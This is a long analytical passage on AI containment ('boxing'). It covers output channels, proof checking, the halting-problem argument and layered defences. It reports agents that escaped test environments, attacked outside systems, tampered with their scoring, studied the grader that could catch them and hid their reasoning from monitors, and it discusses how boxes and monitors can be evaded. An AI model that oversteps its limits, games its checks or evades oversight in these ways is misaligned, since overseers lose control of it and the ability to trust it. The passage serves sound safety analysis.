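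A computational physicist who blogs as titotal thinks the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading, because no amount of thinking makes up for missing data. A film of two apples falling side by side shows them moving straight down, not towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. The attraction is real but so weak that in ten seconds it would move two 100-gram apples half a metre apart by only about a billionth of a metre each. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a case to keep out draughts to measure such a force.

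Many other theories would also fit the film. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Most of the millions of bits in a photograph repeat one another. This weakens the reply that a photograph contains far more information than the basic laws of physics, which might fit into a few thousand bits. After 2,000 frames of an apple accelerating steadily, the next frame adds almost nothing, and even a very expensive camera records nothing useful if its lens cap is on.

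The objection is convincing about the apple. Even if relativity were among the superintelligence's many hypotheses, it wouldn't know which one to act on. The objection is much less reassuring about real AI systems, as titotal accepts, because none would have so little data. Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, including material on human psychology, computer security and the AI-Box Experiment itself. A shortage of data would protect people only if they had deliberately withheld it from the system.

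### The leakproof box

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested keeping a system ignorant in this way by creating it inside a simulated world, where it could do as it liked without acting directly on ours. People could watch it and decide whether it was safe. In the ideal version, which he called leakproof, nothing would get out.

Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, and at a minimum they have to observe it. Observing it lets information out of the box, and that information may change what they do.

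He added that the keepers would have to stop information from getting in. They could not talk to the system or let it read human texts, and even then, it might learn something about its designers from quirks in its world. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly get out. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier, less capable systems.

A box with no output is useless. It can't help anyone cure a disease, and its keepers can't use it to find out whether the system is safe. But this shows only that a useful box needs some opening. Chalmers moves quickly from there to the conclusion that a superintelligence would escape, but whether it could escape depends on how much can get through the opening and what people do with it.

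### What could the keepers safely let out?

One way to compare openings is to count the different messages a system could send through each. If it can answer only yes or no, once, it has two possible messages, and the keepers will do one of two things they have already considered.

Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one design from a million, but a hostile system could use them to steer the keepers to whichever design suited it. In a two-hour conversation, a system might write 5,000 words. If it had about 1,000 suitable words to choose from at each point, the number of possible conversations would have 15,001 digits.

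| What comes out | Possible messages | What the keepers gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nothing | They may open the box because it is no use to them shut |
| One yes or no | 2 | One answer, which they have to take on trust | A false answer leads them to the worse of two plans |
| A proof that a machine checks and then deletes | 2 ("valid" or "not valid") | Certainty that one theorem is true | A flaw in the checker lets a bad proof through |
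| Two hours of free conversation | A number with 15,001 digits | Explanations, designs and advice on any subject | The system persuades someone to free it, or its advice does so unnoticed |

A system limited to yes or no can convey extra information by choosing when to answer. If its keepers notice which second of a minute the answer arrives in, it has 120 possible messages instead of two. The keepers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but lying is harder to prevent. If they ask which of two plans is safer, a hostile system can name the more dangerous one, and they may have no way to tell.

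A mathematical proof largely removes the need for trust, because a fairly simple program can check every step. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check.

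The volunteers and researchers who work on Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four grounds: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one separately written checker went through nearly 1.5 million declarations without finding an error. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and was still unfinished. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result long before they understood it.

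Claude was not in a box, and Alpöge worked with it for months. But a boxed system could deliver a proof in the same form. The keepers would choose a theorem, and the system would pass its proof to a checker. The checker would report "valid" or "not valid" and then delete the proof. A hostile system could hold back a proof it had found, but it could not get a false theorem accepted unless the checker had a flaw.

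Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists questions posed by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, including whether a proof relies on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that does the final checking. A hostile superintelligence would have good reason to look for such a bug, so its keepers would want several checkers written by different programmers. They would also need to isolate the machine that compiled the proof, because compiling a Lean library can run programs contained in it.

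The main drawback is that the keepers would get very little. They would learn that a theorem was true but would lose the ideas in the proof. If they kept the proof to study, they would be reading a very long message from the system, which could have chosen among countless valid ways to write it. Few practical problems can be stated as theorems anyway. Nobody can write down in Lean, for example, what it means for a drug to cure malaria. Software with a proof that it met its specification would be more useful, but the software itself would then leave the box, and the proof would cover only what the specification mentioned.

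A boxed system might also be both secure and useful for some problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them. Since each number has only one set of prime factors, a system that gave them in order of size could not hide a message in its choice of answer. A school timetable is also easy to check, but thousands of timetables might work, so the system could choose one for reasons of its own.

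The more useful an output is, the more freedom it generally gives the system. Vinge thought that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would clearly be less able than one without them, so commercial competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He was writing about rules built into the machine's mind, but a company that accepted only yes-or-no answers from its system would face the same competition.

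### Could a program check for harm?

Keepers who wanted more than theorems might use a second program to inspect each action the system proposed and block any that were harmful. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use a famous result in computer science to argue that no such program could be perfect.

The result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every possible program and input. Suppose somebody had written one that could. Somebody else could then write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and did the opposite. It would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run for ever, so the prediction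 would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any computation that can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs this computation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
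4. HaltHarm does harm if the computation stops, and does none if it runs for ever.
5. So by inspecting HaltHarm, Harm would reveal whether the computation stops. No program can do that for every computation, so a perfect Harm can't exist.

The Riemann hypothesis provides an example. Mathematicians have found an inequality that holds for every whole number if and only if the hypothesis is true. The computation could test one number after another and stop at the first that broke the inequality. HaltHarm would then do harm only if the hypothesis were false. This program is harmless, but nobody could have proved that before November 2026.

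To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem. In an earlier version (2016), they called containment impossible in principle, but in the journal version they say this only of "total containment".

### What the proof doesn't rule out

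The theorem is correct, but it is about a checker that has to be right about every possible program, whereas keepers need to know about only one system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the month after the journal version came out. The reply points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can easily prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable.

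Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that now counts against them. To show that even tiny programs are hard to predict, they mention about 40 with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which five-state programs stop and which run for ever, and a computer checked the proof. No method does this for programs of every size, but people could do it for these by studying them.

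Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds one of the strongest versions of the pessimistic view. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. A superintelligence would be far harder to verify. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk, but the halting problem doesn't establish that practical difficulty. The argument from the halting problem is still popular. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, uses Turing's result and a related result by Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. CSER's distinction between all programs and one program applies to this paper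 too.

A checker can also be useful even if it is too cautious. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if its keepers can stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. A checker that blocks everything it can't prove safe doesn't meet this definition, because it will block some safe actions. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are safe, and the checker can prove that 300 are safe. It blocks the other 700, including every harmful one, so the keepers lose two-thirds of the safe actions but come to no harm. Alfonseca and colleagues say that any real checker will make some errors, however few. Those errors could all be refusals of safe actions.

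Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar. They accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary system is safe, but argue that people can build safe systems from parts already proved safe. They would also force a system to stop after a fixed number of steps, so that it always produces an output, which a second program can judge and replace with a harmless one if necessary. A system that runs in a loop, as AI agents do, needs a limit on the whole loop as well.

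Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part is writing the program that judges harm. Somebody has to define harm precisely enough for a computer to detect it. That is easy for a command to a boiler, where the limit is a temperature, but nobody knows how to do it for advice about a country's economy. This difficulty doesn't come from the impossibility proofs, so it would remain even if the halting problem could be solved.

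The theorem also doesn't address physical isolation. HaltHarm is dangerous because it contains an instruction that harms people, but on an unconnected computer in a sealed room, it could reach that instruction without hurting anyone. The journal version assumes, for the sake of argument, that perfect confinement already works, and asks how experts could be certain that a system was harmless before they let it out. The proof is therefore about the decision to open the box or to carry out what the system proposes.

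Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for epidemics, poverty or climate change, which require it to take in the state of the whole world. CSER replies that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do would not have to run arbitrary programs. The two sides disagree about how useful a restricted system could be, which computability theory can't settle. An output that a machine can check completely, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may be extremely valuable, at least to mathematicians, but nobody has yet found an equally safe way to receive a treatment for an epidemic.

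## Is an imperfect box worth having?

Even if no box can be both perfect and useful, an imperfect one might be worth the trouble. Banks lock their vaults although a skilled thief could drill through the door, because the door keeps out most thieves and delays the rest until the police arrive. A box might similarly stop some escape attempts by an AI and delay others, but that depends on how clever the AI is and whether anyone responds to the warning signs.

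In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They chose this narrow system because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than people expected. They found considerable difficulties with the oracle too, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They therefore argue for boxing by comparing a confined system with the same system unconfined.

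### What a leaky box can do

Most systems people will confine in the near future are not superintelligences. An agent that tidies a company's files may delete the wrong ones, but if it is working on a copy, the mistake does almost no harm. In the stories where a prisoner always gets out, such as Vinge's and Yudkowsky's, the prisoner is far quicker or cleverer than its captors. Shulman expected boxing to work better when the difference in ability was modest.

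A box also lets people study behaviour that would be dangerous in the open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that depended on this. The company suspected that its models picked up bad habits from faulty training exercises in which cheating could earn a high score. To find out, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises, then ran it in simulations where a second AI made up the result of every action, so nothing the model did reached a real computer. The model broke out of its simulated confinement, attacked other organisations' simulated systems and tampered with its scoring. Models without this training did nothing as bad in the same simulations.

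Good behaviour in a box is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, since a system that realises it is being tested may behave well only for the test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say the most advanced internal models at the two companies sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

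A box can also buy time, which is worth as much as the keepers make of it. Suppose a system keeps trying to get out, and the keepers shut it down for good the first time they notice a failed attempt. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *n* is the chance that it fails and the keepers notice, then:

chance that the system gets out = *s* / (*s* + *n*)

The figures in this table are invented.

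| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that it fails and the keepers notice | Chance that the system gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% |

The wall is equally strong in the first and third rows, but the system is ten times as likely to get out in the third because the keepers seldom notice its failed attempts. A wall that stops 99 attempts in 100 is useless in the long run if nobody is watching it. The calculation assumes that the system makes many attempts, all equally likely to succeed, but a system might instead wait and make only one, when its chances were best.

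### RAND's case for delay

Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment of a superintelligence may never exist. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their RAND report of the same name, they suggest that safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits might still "deny, delay, and expose" what it was trying to do. This hypothesis still needs testing. Engineers who secure computers and buildings already work this way. They assume that any defence can fail, and try to make an attack slow, expensive and easy to notice.

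Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. They suppose AIvan to be more and more capable, until it can invent new physics, and at each stage Alice and Bob add a defence. Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which they use once and throw away.

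The one-time pad shows how a safeguard can hold against a mind of any intelligence. Suppose Alice wants to send one letter of the alphabet. She shifts it by a random number of places from 0 to 25, which only she and Bob know, and sends the result, Q. AIvan sees the Q, but every shift was equally likely, so the Q contains no information about the original letter. More thinking wouldn't help AIvan work it out. titotal made much the same point about the film of the falling apple.

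AIvan could still steal the key, or talk Bob into reading the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI could use people to get round the defences, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and that an AI that tries it risks exposing itself. They would require several people to authorise anything important, or split a secret so that no single person holds all of it.

Attackers with only human intelligence have already beaten some of the defences on the list. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Engineers find the weaknesses in a defence by testing it over years, and a system that improved quickly might not give them that long. The example is also easier than boxing an AI because Alice and Bob want nothing from AIvan and can try to shut it out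 completely, while the keepers of a boxed AI want it to do useful work. RAND's hypothesis is therefore more promising for protecting a few vital things, such as missile launch codes, than for getting safe advice from a superintelligence.

### From the sealed machine to the working agent

Writers of the 1990s and 2000s pictured a sealed machine with one gatekeeper. AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and give them from the start much of what the AI in Yudkowsky's game had to argue for. Jess Weatherbed, a technology journalist, reports that Anthropic lets Claude open files and use the browser and apps on a customer's computer even while the customer is away, so the customer can't always act as gatekeeper.

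Strict confinement is now used mainly in tests, and it has failed there too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped during testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute then reported that agents in their own tests had taken unauthorised actions on real outside systems.

Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, doesn't think the OpenAI case shows an AI going rogue. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, he says the models pursued the objective they had been given, further than their operators expected. He compares them to a dog told to fetch a ball by an owner who has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. Buckley blames the engineers for carelessness, and warns that "capability is not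 the same thing as intent". Other experts also blamed the incidents on preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026).

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI agents, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the test environments, because the agents will be much more capable in six months. If they still have the same motives, they will look just as hard for security holes. She wants companies and governments to develop training that leaves models with no wish to cheat.

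Buckley and Cotra agree about more than the headlines suggest. He also wants robust containment, several layers of defence and independent scrutiny, and she doesn't claim that the agents wanted to rebel. But one of her findings doesn't fit the story of the dog. A dog would stop searching once it had the ball, whereas the agents already had the answers to their test when they went on to study the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents combines both views, blaming a failure of security but also its models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

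The agents gained ways to act that nobody had meant to give them, and they did so by being good at their work. That matters more to the dispute about thinking and doing than their motives do. None of them was a superintelligence. However, the testers had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the events are less informative about how well a carefully built box would hold.

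### Five objections to relying on a box

A box can make its owners overconfident. Suppose it cuts each project's chance of disaster from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and its owners feel so safe that they run five projects instead of one. The chance of at least one disaster then rises to nearly 5 per cent. Anthropic showed something like this overconfidence in 2026. It admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence in its tests.

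Engineers usually look for weaknesses by attacking their own defences, and Anthropic now has unreleased models try to break out of its test environments so that its staff can repair the weak points. It asks the outside organisations that test its models to do the same, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. This gives the owners a better idea of how strong the box is, but they still can't be sure that a model will report every hole it finds.

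Cotra's remark about six months raises a second difficulty, because a box becomes less secure as the system inside it improves. In the table, a system that became ten times better at breaking out went from a 5 per cent chance of escape to 33 per cent, even though the box stayed the same. One reply is that the keepers can also use improved AI to look for holes and watch for escape attempts, but they then have to trust that AI. The people who investigated the OpenAI agents had six days to get through more than 70,000 messages and files, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't believe it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that they have no way to confirm this.

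A better reply is that some defences don't weaken as an AI becomes more capable. A cleverer AI is no better at breaking a one-time pad or at sending data from a computer with no network connection. For defences that do weaken, a company could test the box against each new system before training a more capable one. If the box failed, the company would know to pause, though this would help only if it was willing to do so.

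The third objection is that the first failure may be irreversible. If a superintelligence got out and copied itself around the world, people might never contain it again. In a RAND paper on that situation, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools would probably not offer a reliable solution. Shutting down the internet would badly disrupt society and might not work, because the network has many alternative routes. Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the first one is speculative, and people might lose control of that AI too.

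The failures of 2026 did not end in catastrophe because the systems involved were too weak to cause one. This supports Christiano's expectation that there will be warnings from weaker systems before a catastrophic one exists. But people can easily miss a warning. OpenAI has said that its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare containment measures they can use quickly and adapt. A company might, for instance, rehearse cutting off a whole data centre. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that people have to develop such tools long before the crisis. None of this would help against a system that hid its abilities until it was sure of winning. The objection still holds for such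 a system, and it is a reason not to build one.

Fourth, a careful company may have careless rivals. If ten companies each have a 5 per cent chance per year of letting a dangerous system loose, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40 per cent. If one company builds a box that reduces its own chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls only to 38 per cent, but it falls to just under 10 per cent if all ten do the same.

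Confinement also takes more work than its supporters once thought. Shulman expected boxing to need few resources, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. A rival that skipped this work could have used those months to get ahead. Anthropic and Cotra both conclude that companies need common rules. Anthropic wants a lawful way to coordinate the pace of development that outsiders can verify, and Cotra wants rules that somebody enforces "uniformly and fairly". The risk of falling behind is therefore a reason to require every company to use a box. It gives a single company little reason to go without one, since its own system may be the one that escapes.

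The last objection, the commercial pressure to connect AI systems to everything, is the hardest to answer. A sealed AI can't book a flight, answer a customer or run an experiment, and people will pay for one that can. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments in laboratories and factories. The standard should make connecting such equipment, which typically takes weeks or months, much quicker. Kelly expected the need for experiments to hold AI back, but companies have a good commercial reason to remove that limit.

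Connection can come in degrees, however. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, a computer security term for giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that schedules deliveries may need to see the warehouse's stock but not its bank account. Restricting access this way limits the damage from a single mistake and leaves the agent almost as useful. But useful tasks often require a lot of access. An agent that arranges business trips needs a payment card, an email account and permission to write to strangers, which would already give it a foothold.

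### Is a company a box?

AI companies can also confine a system by using it themselves and never releasing it. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

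Restricting the system to internal use limits who can give it instructions. This keeps criminals from using it and leaves fewer people for the company to watch or for the system to persuade.

But this kind of box doesn't necessarily restrict what the system can reach. Developers use their best models to write code and do research, so an internal model may use the company's computers every day, sometimes to work on the software that will train or monitor its successors. If a system can use its means of action to gain more, computers are among the most valuable things a hostile system could have, and an AI company has many of them. An internal agent with a developer's permissions may be less confined than a public chatbot in a browser window.

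Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

The events of 2026 support Anthropic's statement. One of the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release, so withholding a model from the public did not stop it from reaching outside computers. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which confines it much more strictly but also makes it useless. In *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) writes that the UK's AI Security Institute concluded more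 generally that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority in internal research or other privileged settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

Internal use could still be part of a real box if the company also limited the model's connections. Anthropic, for example, has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody allows it. The company would then have the same difficulty as the keepers of an oracle, who want its work but have to check it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Outsiders would also have less chance to examine a model used only inside the company, so they would depend on the company to report what went wrong.

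### Guarding what a system could act through

If some systems will escape their boxes and others will never be put in one, people can also protect what a hostile system would need. Lanier recommended controlling dangerous devices instead of algorithms.

For machines, boxing means setting limits that hold no matter who gives the orders. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a robot arm, whose speed and angles the Model Hardware Standard can restrict. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions that rely on AI. The strength of a limit depends on whether it is set in software or built into the hardware. An AI that broke into the controlling computer might change a limit stored in a file, but it couldn't make a small motor turn faster than its construction allows.

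Laboratories would have to check who was ordering experiments and materials, especially from suppliers that make DNA to order. One careless supplier could undo the work of the rest. Power companies would follow Mittelsteadt's advice to isolate their plants' controls, and would need a practised way to cut the supply to a data centre. Armed forces would make sure that no software could launch a nuclear weapon, and that several people had to agree to any launch.

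Lee recommends precautions like these whether or not a rogue AI ever appears, and people are already using AI to attack computers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets.

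Guarding the means of action also partly answers the objection about rivals, since a well-protected power station resists systems from careless and careful companies alike. It can't replace confinement, though. Thousands of hospitals, utilities and laboratories would have to act, many of them with little money, whereas only a few companies train the most capable systems. People can also guard only what they know to be dangerous, and in 1933 they didn't know that uranium was. Ordinary means such as money, email and willing helpers are too widespread to lock up. A box restricts a system's access to all these means at once, including those nobody has thought of, but only while it holds.

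The two kinds of protection are most useful together when they fail for different reasons. If a hostile system had one chance in ten of leaving its box and one in ten of then taking over a power station, it would have one chance in 100 of doing both. But if the box and the power station ran the same software, one undiscovered flaw might let the system do both, and the chance would be closer to one in ten. An operator can avoid some of that risk by fitting a valve that physically can't open past a safe point, but then nobody can open it further when there is a good reason to.
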